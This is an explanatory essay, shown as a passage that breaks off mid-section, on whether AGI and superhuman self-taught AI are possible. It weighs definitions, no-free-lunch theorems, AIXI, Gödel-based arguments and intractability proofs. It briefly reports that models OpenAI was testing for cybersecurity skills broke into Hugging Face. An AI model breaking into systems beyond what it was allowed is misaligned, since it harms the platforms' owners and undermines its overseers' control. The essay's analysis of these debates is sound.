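# Is artificial general intelligence with self-taught superhuman skills possible?

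## What exactly is said to be impossible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that performs at about the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build one. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect such a machine to then acquire skills beyond any human's, largely by teaching itself. Other researchers reply that nobody has given a good reason to expect this.

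Six of them, two philosophers and four computer scientists, put that reply bluntly in November 2026. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) called the expectation that AI companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". No one really knows how to do it, they wrote, and anyone who did would have done it already. They were responding to two months of alarm. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive who stayed there, put the risk of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). The six concluded that any rational estimate of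 that risk should be minuscule, and that the danger to worry about is the energy the AGI race consumes.

Their main target was *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI. According to the six, the paper predicts that machines will fully automate AI research by 2028. It actually says that "tentative extrapolations" point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". That is harder to call baseless than a flat prediction would be. Much of the quarrel is about wording like this, both what people mean by AGI and what they mean by calling it possible.

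### What counts as AGI

Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define "AGI" as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They point out that the first AGI would be superhuman at many tasks on the day it arrived, because current models already beat people at many things.

Superintelligence (their "ASI") is a far higher standard: a system that outdoes large groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people with better tools can do more. Without a cut-off, humans could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the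 problem.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go, meets neither definition. It has a superhuman skill, meaning it outperforms the best humans in one domain, but it lacks general competence. Genewein and colleagues see a continuum between AGI and superintelligence. They illustrate it with a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised earlier. The measure averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle generate, giving simpler tasks more weight. They use it to show what "more general" could mean rather than applying it literally.

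OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding in that trained people do most paid work, and a machine that only matched the median human would be worse at accounting than an accountant. It is also narrower, because it leaves out anything nobody pays for. The definition once had financial consequences, because OpenAI had signed an agreement with Microsoft that depended on knowing when AGI had arrived. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out how awkward this was. By September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the term no longer had any effect in the contract. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this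 to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) requires it to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Its definition includes real-world power, whereas DeepMind's measures performance on tasks.

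Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and level of ability as the same thing. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that, on this view, AGI arrived years ago with language models. But Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's and would learn better from much less reading.

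Hattiangadi's own standard is different again. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the announcement of a public talk, she says that most people misconceive AGI, and that the right conception depends on what it would take for an artificial system "to think like a human". According to her project description, the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Studies of artificial general intelligence*, many benchmarks test only performance and so cannot distinguish imitation from the real thing. On that standard, a machine could do nearly all cognitive work as well as a person and still not be AGI. "Companies will not soon achieve AGI" might then be true even if machines with every ability that alarmed people have in mind were on sale. The six do not say in their essay which standard they are using, and their claim is much bolder on DeepMind's standard than on Hattiangadi's.

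### How engineers make these systems

The machines in dispute are neural networks. A neural network passes information through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. These start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), so an untrained network produces noise. To train it, engineers feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer and compute the size of the error. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and shifts all of them a little in the better direction. The engineers repeat this over an enormous number of examples. In symbols, training looks for weights that make the average

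(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where f is the network, xᵢ is one of the n examples, yᵢ is the right answer to it, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between the answer and the output. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody could, since there are billions of them.

In a large language model, the examples come from text. The input is a passage and the right answer is the word that came next (strictly, the next "token", which may be only part of a word). The network gives a probability for every candidate, and training raises the probability of the one that occurred. No person has to label anything, so much of the internet can serve as training material. To produce text, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Good prediction takes more than grammar. A network that reliably continues "the capital of Peru is" has picked up some geography, and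 one that reliably continues "17 times 6 is" has picked up some arithmetic.

Training of this kind makes a model resemble its examples. With reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a problem. A verifier checks which attempts succeeded, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The verifier may be the rules of a game, a set of software tests or a program that checks proofs. Humans don't have to supply correct answers as long as there is some way to recognise them, so it is sensible to aim for self-taught skills beyond the human level. Chan and colleagues credit much recent progress in mathematics and coding to feedback that is fast and easy to check. They treat how widely the approach generalises as an open question, because feedback in fields such as biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

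An AI agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model outputs a command, such as to run a program or search a database. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text input, and the model outputs the next command. Calling such a system autonomous means that it can pursue a task through many steps without human direction, not that it is conscious or has free will. Hattiangadi and colleagues accept roughly this description but object to the comparison with humans that the word "agent" invites. In 2023 the best agents could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and by 2026, Chan and colleagues report, they could complete tasks that take hours to days.

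### Four senses of "possible"

Someone who calls AGI possible, or impossible, may have any of four things in mind.

- It is conceivable, meaning that the description contains no contradiction. A machine that prints the largest prime number fails here, because there is no largest prime.
- Physics allows it. A spaceship that outruns light is conceivable and fails here.
- Known methods can reach it. Physics seems to allow a cable from the ground to orbit, but nobody can make a strong enough material in anything like the length.
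- It is near. Engineers have a fair idea of how to land people on Mars, and nobody will do it next year.

If the idea of AGI were contradictory, or if a law of physics forbade it, every claim lower on the list would also be true. Showing that AGI is not near would not establish any of the other claims. However, AGI could be near even if known methods cannot reach it, because somebody may be about to find a new method.

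The main sceptics object at different points on this list. Mueller thinks the concept of general intelligence is empty, which is an objection to its being conceivable, since there is then no definite thing that could be physically possible or that engineers could build. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, and her colleagues argue that making a humanlike mind by learning from data is intractable, meaning that it can be done in principle but the time or resources needed grow impossibly fast with the size of the problem. Their objection is to reaching such a mind, and it covers every method of learning from data, including those nobody has invented yet.

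Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go furthest, claiming that no method will ever produce AGI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, not merely distant or difficult. They say that mathematics cannot adequately model systems as complex as a human being in an open environment, and that without a model a computer has nothing to run. Their argument does not depend on the speed or quality of hardware, or on the mind being beyond physics, and they call themselves strict materialists.

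Hattiangadi and colleagues claim much less than that. Their essay is about what companies will "soon" do, and its central premise is that nobody knows how to do it. Hattiangadi cannot mean "never", having offered, in a research seminar, a "blueprint" for building a true AGI, one with a capacity for moral action.

Hattiangadi gave a fuller version of the "nobody knows how" argument in a video clip, saying that no one can state exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. That is true, but it was also true of AlphaGo, since no one could have listed in advance the operations by which it picks a winning move. Its builders knew how to run a training procedure, which produced those operations, so being unable to specify a machine's operations in advance doesn't show that it can't be built. Optimists still need to give some reason to think that a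 training procedure they can afford will lead to general competence. The six are right that no one has a precise roadmap and that a bottleneck could turn up in hardware, in data or in some idea that cognitive science has yet to produce.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who works at the same Stockholm institute as Hattiangadi, answered the clip within days of the essay. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) observed that her argument relies on only one fact about AI, that smarter-than-human AI does not exist yet, and so would dismiss every future technology. His example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that atomic nuclei held huge amounts of energy but that anyone who looked to them for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in August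 1939 he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Rutherford had good evidence that no known method worked, but this was not evidence that none ever would, and one was found within twelve years.

The same history should also caution the other side. Physicists had known for some thirty years that the energy was there, but could not tell from this when anyone would use it. Someone who predicted in 1905, based on the energy in the atom, that there would be power stations within a decade would have been wrong by about forty years. Häggström also chose his example with hindsight, from technologies that did arrive. It shows that "nobody knows how" does not imply "the chance is negligible", but the actual chance has to be estimated from other evidence.

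Arguments that AGI is possible in principle do not show that it can be built in practice. The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so physics evidently allows general intelligence in at least one kind of matter, but the brain's existence does not show how to build an artificial version. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function of that sort, some setting of the weights would produce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not establish whether training on finite data will ever find that setting.

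Critics who accept that AI is advancing quickly now mostly dispute how soon superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be. The philosopher Dan Williams, who counts himself a sceptic about imminent superintelligence, reviewed the case for doubt in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He concluded that the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, and superintelligence more uneven and less powerful. He found no conclusive argument even for that. His kind of scepticism also assumes that a machine could in principle replicate whatever underlies human abilities, so it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is impossible. That claim has to rest on the arguments of Mueller, van Rooij, and Landgrebe and Smith.

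## Is "general intelligence" a coherent goal for a machine?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AGI an empty construct in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). He thinks the two sides have nothing to disagree about. If he is right, no company can be close to AGI or far from it.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more political complaint. They call the term "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. Mark Zuckerberg has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. In a leaked agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, a test that a narrow program with enough customers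 could pass. Hanna and Bender think the term helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money.

They may well be right about the motives, but a prediction can be true even if somebody profits from it. A vague word such as "tall" can also have clear cases. If a machine did every desk job better than the people who now do it, most people would call it AGI even without an agreed definition. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) draw a more modest conclusion from the same confusion in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They list six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, starting with an "illusion of consensus", and argue that such talk keeps researchers from choosing effective goals.

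### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, objects to the word "general". In December 2025 he called general intelligence "complete BS", The Decoder reported. Two months later, he and three co-authors set out the reasoning in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people call human intelligence general only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

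Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. Carlsen would lose to a good chess program, which is no longer difficult to write. So he is good at chess for a human, but humans are bad at chess. Walking is easy for people and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers. They attribute this to evolution, which honed the skills our ancestors needed to survive. They see humans as specialists who adapt remarkably well within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

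Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve. But he said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that today's large AI models could too, because both are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation that can be written as a step-by-step procedure.

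Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this description of brains. They reply that even if it is correct, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver" of all possible problems.

Neither argument is convincing, because Hassabis's standard for generality is too easy to meet and LeCun's is too hard. By Hassabis's standard, a twenty-year-old laptop that blindly tried one program after another would qualify, since with enough time and memory it would find a program that plays chess and another that parses Russian. Nobody would call it intelligent. By LeCun's standard, nothing could count as general, because every finite thing can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The word would then no longer distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. The two differ in how many worthwhile things each can learn to do, and how quickly. People have learned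 calculus and how to land aircraft, and evolution can't have prepared them for either in any detail.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The mathematician David Wolpert proved versions for learning from examples in the 1990s, and in 1997 he and William Macready published one for search, the task of finding the best option among many.

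A small example shows why. Suppose the task is to predict the last bit of a three-bit string from the first two, and all eight possible strings are equally likely. After any opening, such as 01, the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Repeating the previous bit gives the right answer for 000, 011, 100 and 111 and the wrong answer for the other four strings. Guessing the opposite of the previous bit is right for exactly those other four. There are sixteen possible methods, because there are four openings and two possible guesses for each, and every method is right on four of the eight strings.

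*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a harder version, in which the method has to predict all three bits in turn. There are 128 possible methods. Each makes no mistakes on one string, one mistake on three strings, two on another three, and three on the remaining one. These totals are the same however clever the method is, and only the strings in each group differ.

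In general, for any two methods a and b,

Σ S(a, f) = Σ S(b, f)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f of a given kind, and S(a, f) measures how well method a does on the parts of f that it hasn't already seen. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than guessing on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a machine able to do literally anything computable is not feasible.

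This is hard to apply to the real world because the sum counts every problem equally. Even a little regularity can make one method better than another. Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each come up a quarter of the time, and the other six strings a twelfth of the time each. Then repeating the previous bit works two times in three, and the contrary method only one time in three.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that counting all problems equally amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. After a million 0s in a row, the next bit would still be as likely to be 1 as 0, so all methods would do equally well. They keep a weaker result that doesn't need this assumption. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it fails and another method succeeds, so there is no universal learner.

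Real problems have a great deal of regularity, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure by how far a computer can compress the data. Real datasets compress well, although hardly any possible strings do. At most about one string in a thousand can be shortened by eleven bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into grids, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The grids didn't depict anything, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. The language model GPT-3 also favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models. If the world's problems tend towards simplicity and neural networks do too, then one kind of network can do well at many unrelated tasks.

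For search, mathematicians know exactly when the theorem holds. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. If you cut a map of the Alps into tiny squares and shuffle them, the result doesn't match any landscape on Earth. A climber looking for the highest point does well by walking uphill in the Alps, but no better than chance on the shuffled map. Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

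Wolpert never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) he says that nobody should read the theorems as advocating that assumption. But he also warns against dismissing them too quickly, because we can know that the world has some regularity without knowing which method suits it. Across all possible worlds, a scientist who always adopts whichever theory did worst on new data does as well as one who adopts the theory that did best, and logic alone can't show that we live in a world where the second does better. In the eighteenth century, David Hume raised much the same problem about all reasoning from experience, and it is as real for people as for machines.

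The theorem also covers brains, and people have broad abilities, so it doesn't rule out a machine with broad abilities. If a machine did better than people at medicine, law, engineering and everything else people care about, the theorem implies that people would do better on some other problems. Those could all be problems like the shuffled map, which nobody has any reason to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. This assumes that the tasks get roughly equal shares and have little in common, but they have a lot in common. Learning arithmetic, for example, helps with accounting, physics and carpentry. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the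 same weights. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse than a specialist at either task, unless it has specialised parts. Many large models already have such parts and send each query to some of them. By LeCun's standard, a system like that would be a collection of specialists, but the distinction would hardly matter to someone whose job it could do.

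### A score for every computable task

The measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter does what LeCun thinks pointless, and covers all tasks at once. Legg and Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

with these symbols:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
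- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

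The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives an environment with a ten-bit program a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million. Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that got full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125, while an agent that got half the reward in all three would score about 0.44.

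The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because the weights are unequal. When simpler problems are more likely, some methods are better than others. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed this for learning from labelled examples in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011).

Hutter's agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted it and lowers the rest. It then works out how much reward each possible plan would bring, averaged over all these environments and weighted by their probability, and takes the first step of the best plan. It explores without being told to, because the best plan includes finding something out when that is likely to bring more reward later.

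No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that fits some data means checking all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell a slow program from one that will run forever. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even a procedure that keeps revising its answer can't always settle on the action AIXI would take. They also proved that such a procedure does exist for an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible, however small. That procedure is not practical either, and according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

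AIXI is an upper limit that no real machine can reach, but this does not count against AGI. Engineers build useful engines although none can reach the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows. AIXI does at least show that "better at everything, on the whole" can be defined without contradiction, which Mueller would not accept.

The definition has a serious weakness, though. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but thirty extra bits change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. With a strange enough language, strange environments dominate the sum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective", and that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI itself misbehave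 drastically. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, as a basis for the weights.

It is also unclear whether anybody needs an agent that does well in every computable world. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no information about Earth. Google's self-driving system has information about roads, though it would be useless in most computable environments. Genewein and colleagues accept that one could restrict the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, although AIXI would then lose many of its guarantees. Testing an agent on the full sum is impossible, so Legg and Veness (2011) used an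 approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### General at what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence on the choice of tasks is unavoidable. He says the claim "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. For the same reason, he calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error.

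Whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks it faces. This is correct, hardly anyone would deny it, and the proof takes only a few lines. A system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if only the first task ever comes up and fail if only the second does.

Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail, but his proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose a system passes if it fails on no more than 5 percent of tasks. Majumdar makes it fail by adding tasks it can't do until they make up more than 5 percent of the mix. If the system had no failures to begin with, that takes a change of more than 5 percent. A tiny change is enough only if the system was already close to the limit.

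In his last result, he uses Rice's theorem, a classic finding about the limits of computation, to argue that no program can determine correctly for every system, by inspecting its code, whether it is AGI. In particular, a system could not certify itself or its successor in this way. But engineers judge a system by testing it on a sample of tasks, not by reading its code, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share it can complete. Such testing falls short of a proof, and a sample that leaves out the hard cases will mislead, but a company can use it to find out whether one model is better than another.

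Majumdar says his framework "does not argue against progress in artificial intelligence". It even suggests an answer to Mueller, because the blanks are not hard to fill. The tasks could be everything people are paid to do at a computer in 2026, in proportion to the hours they spend on each. The system would pass if it did at least as well as the median worker on 95 percent of them, for no more than the worker's wage. People would argue about the details, and the same system could well pass with one mix of tasks and fail with another. But this is a definite goal that a machine could meet, and it makes sense to ask when one will.

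Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. They expect it to come from a variety of systems, many of them built around internal models of how the world works, and they doubt that predicting the next word will be enough. They leave "useful" undefined, so their goal has some of the vagueness they object to in other people's. It is also more ambitious than matching the median human. LeCun objects to calling such a machine general, but he thinks researchers should try to build it. Like the AGI that some people fear, it would be able to learn skills beyond any human's.

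## Has any theorem ruled it out?

A goal can be clear and still be impossible to reach. For about two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this was impossible. A similar proof that AGI is impossible would end the debate, including arguments about data, funding and dates.

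*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists more than a dozen kinds of theorems about the limits of computers that bear on AI, including the no-free-lunch theorems. Many of them concern what people can predict, explain or guarantee about a machine. A few, such as one on whether anyone could contain a superintelligence, assume that the machine exists. But one line of argument, which starts from Kurt Gödel's work in logic, aims to show that machines will never match the human mind. Another, which starts from the study of how long computations take, aims to show that nobody could build a machine that does so by training it on data.

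### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that are precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. Adding that statement as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system leaves another true statement unproved.

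Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, which the system can express. This allowed him to write a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is mechanical. That would amount to proving the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

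Most of this reasoning is elementary arithmetic, so the system can prove the statement "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly like this:

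1. Suppose that some machine can establish exactly the same truths of arithmetic as a certain human mathematician. A machine follows fixed rules, so its output is the set of theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it has a sentence G that the machine cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, so the two are not equivalent after all.
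5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is equivalent to the mathematician.

Penrose concluded that mathematical insight depends on some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for that process in quantum effects in the brain. His claim applies only to computers. If Penrose were right, a device that used the same physics could presumably have the same insight.

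The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To get further than the machine, the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. S is a complete set of rules for everything the mathematician could ever establish. It might run to billions of lines, and nobody has ever seen such a list, so its consistency is much harder to judge than that of a few textbook axioms. Even experts misjudge much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years working out a logical foundation for arithmetic, and the second volume of his work was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

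Alan Turing had answered the argument before Lucas made it. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing accepted that every machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but he pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect was free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and someone who outdoes one machine on a question has not outdone all machines, since another might answer it correctly. In a 1947 lecture, he had also said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot be intelligent. Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves and then correct the mistake, and a machine could be built to do the same.

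In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that Gödel's result shows at most that if I am a machine, I can't know both which machine I am and that I am consistent. That would limit my self-knowledge, but I could still be a machine. In 1994 Penrose tried to repair the argument by having a mathematician suppose "I am the machine S" and derive a contradiction. David Chalmers replied a year later that the contradiction comes from believing that one's own reasoning is certain to be sound, and that this belief leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine.

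C. H. Whiteley had already offered a simpler illustration in 1962, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else can assert it consistently. This difference arises because the sentence is about Lucas, and it doesn't show that the rest of us have a power of insight he lacked.

### A program that waits for the verdict

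A recent theorem shows that the difference between people and machines matters little. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that inspects computer programs. For each program, it answers "well-behaved" (the program always stops), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". They call the system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if its users assume it is accurate.

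Now write a program that asks the system for its verdict on the program itself. If the verdict is "well-behaved", the program goes into an endless loop. If it is anything else, the program stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "well-behaved", because this answer would make itself false. So it must answer something else, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can work this out in a minute and conclude that the program is well-behaved, which is the one thing the system can never tell them. (This simple version assumes that the system always delivers some verdict. The full proof drops that assumption.)

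Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. They prove the same result for planning and for deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. They find a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

The result is sound, but it depends on strict definitions. A system counts as reasoning at human level only if it can solve every problem for which a human has a proof. A person would fail the same test. Suppose the program consults a careful logician called Alice instead of an AI, and loops forever if she says that it will stop. Alice can't truthfully say that it will stop, but a colleague or an AI system that trusts her can see that it will. The difficulty comes from being the one the program consults, whether that is a person or a machine.

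Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem rules out a machine that people could rely on absolutely and that could also prove everything a person can. This matters to anyone who wants guarantees, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could do as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, since typical people are neither perfectly accurate nor able to prove everything that someone else can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim to separate machines from people in general. They describe the Lucas–Penrose argument as heavily contested, and cite the core objection that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

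Buono (2026) makes a broader claim in the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, arguing that every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system has at least one theorem that it cannot originate but could understand if someone else supplied it. Buono applies this to AI systems, legal systems, economic models and even the formal system used in the proof. Parts of the proof are shaky. For example, Buono says that a computer can decide what such a system can derive because it can list all the derivations, but if the list never ends, listing alone can't show that a missing derivation will never appear. If brains are finite systems that follow rules, the claimed limit would apply to them too, so it couldn't explain why people should be able to do something that machines can't.

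Even if Lucas had been right, he would have shown only that people can recognise the truth of certain peculiar sentences that a given machine can't prove. No ordinary job depends on those sentences. Like the fact that no computer can run AIXI, Gödel's theorem rules out a perfect system but not a competent one. Mathematicians have made progress for almost a century despite the theorem, and AI systems now find new proofs under the same restriction.

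### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

The other argument is that finding the right program by training on data is intractable, even if the mind is a kind of computation and a computer could therefore have one in principle.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A method whose running time doubles with each extra bit of input soon becomes too slow to use. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. After half a century of trying, nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists believe that none exists.

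The claim about AGI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI and has better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it, b. The examples contain no errors or bias. She can use any machine learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Apart from time, her only constraint is that the program must be no longer than some limit K, which represents her available memory.

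They call her task AI-by-Learning. She succeeds if, with probability at least δ(n), she finds a program A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

with these symbols:

- n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the share of possible behaviours that are humanlike in that situation, and so the chance of picking one at random.
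- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance.
- δ(n) is how often the engineer's method has to produce such a program.

Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, provided that they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. These requirements are extremely weak. Suppose there are only two possible behaviours and one of them is humanlike, so guessing succeeds half the time. If a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe, and ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, then the program needs to be right only 50.1 percent of the time, and the engineer needs to find such a program only once in a thousand attempts.

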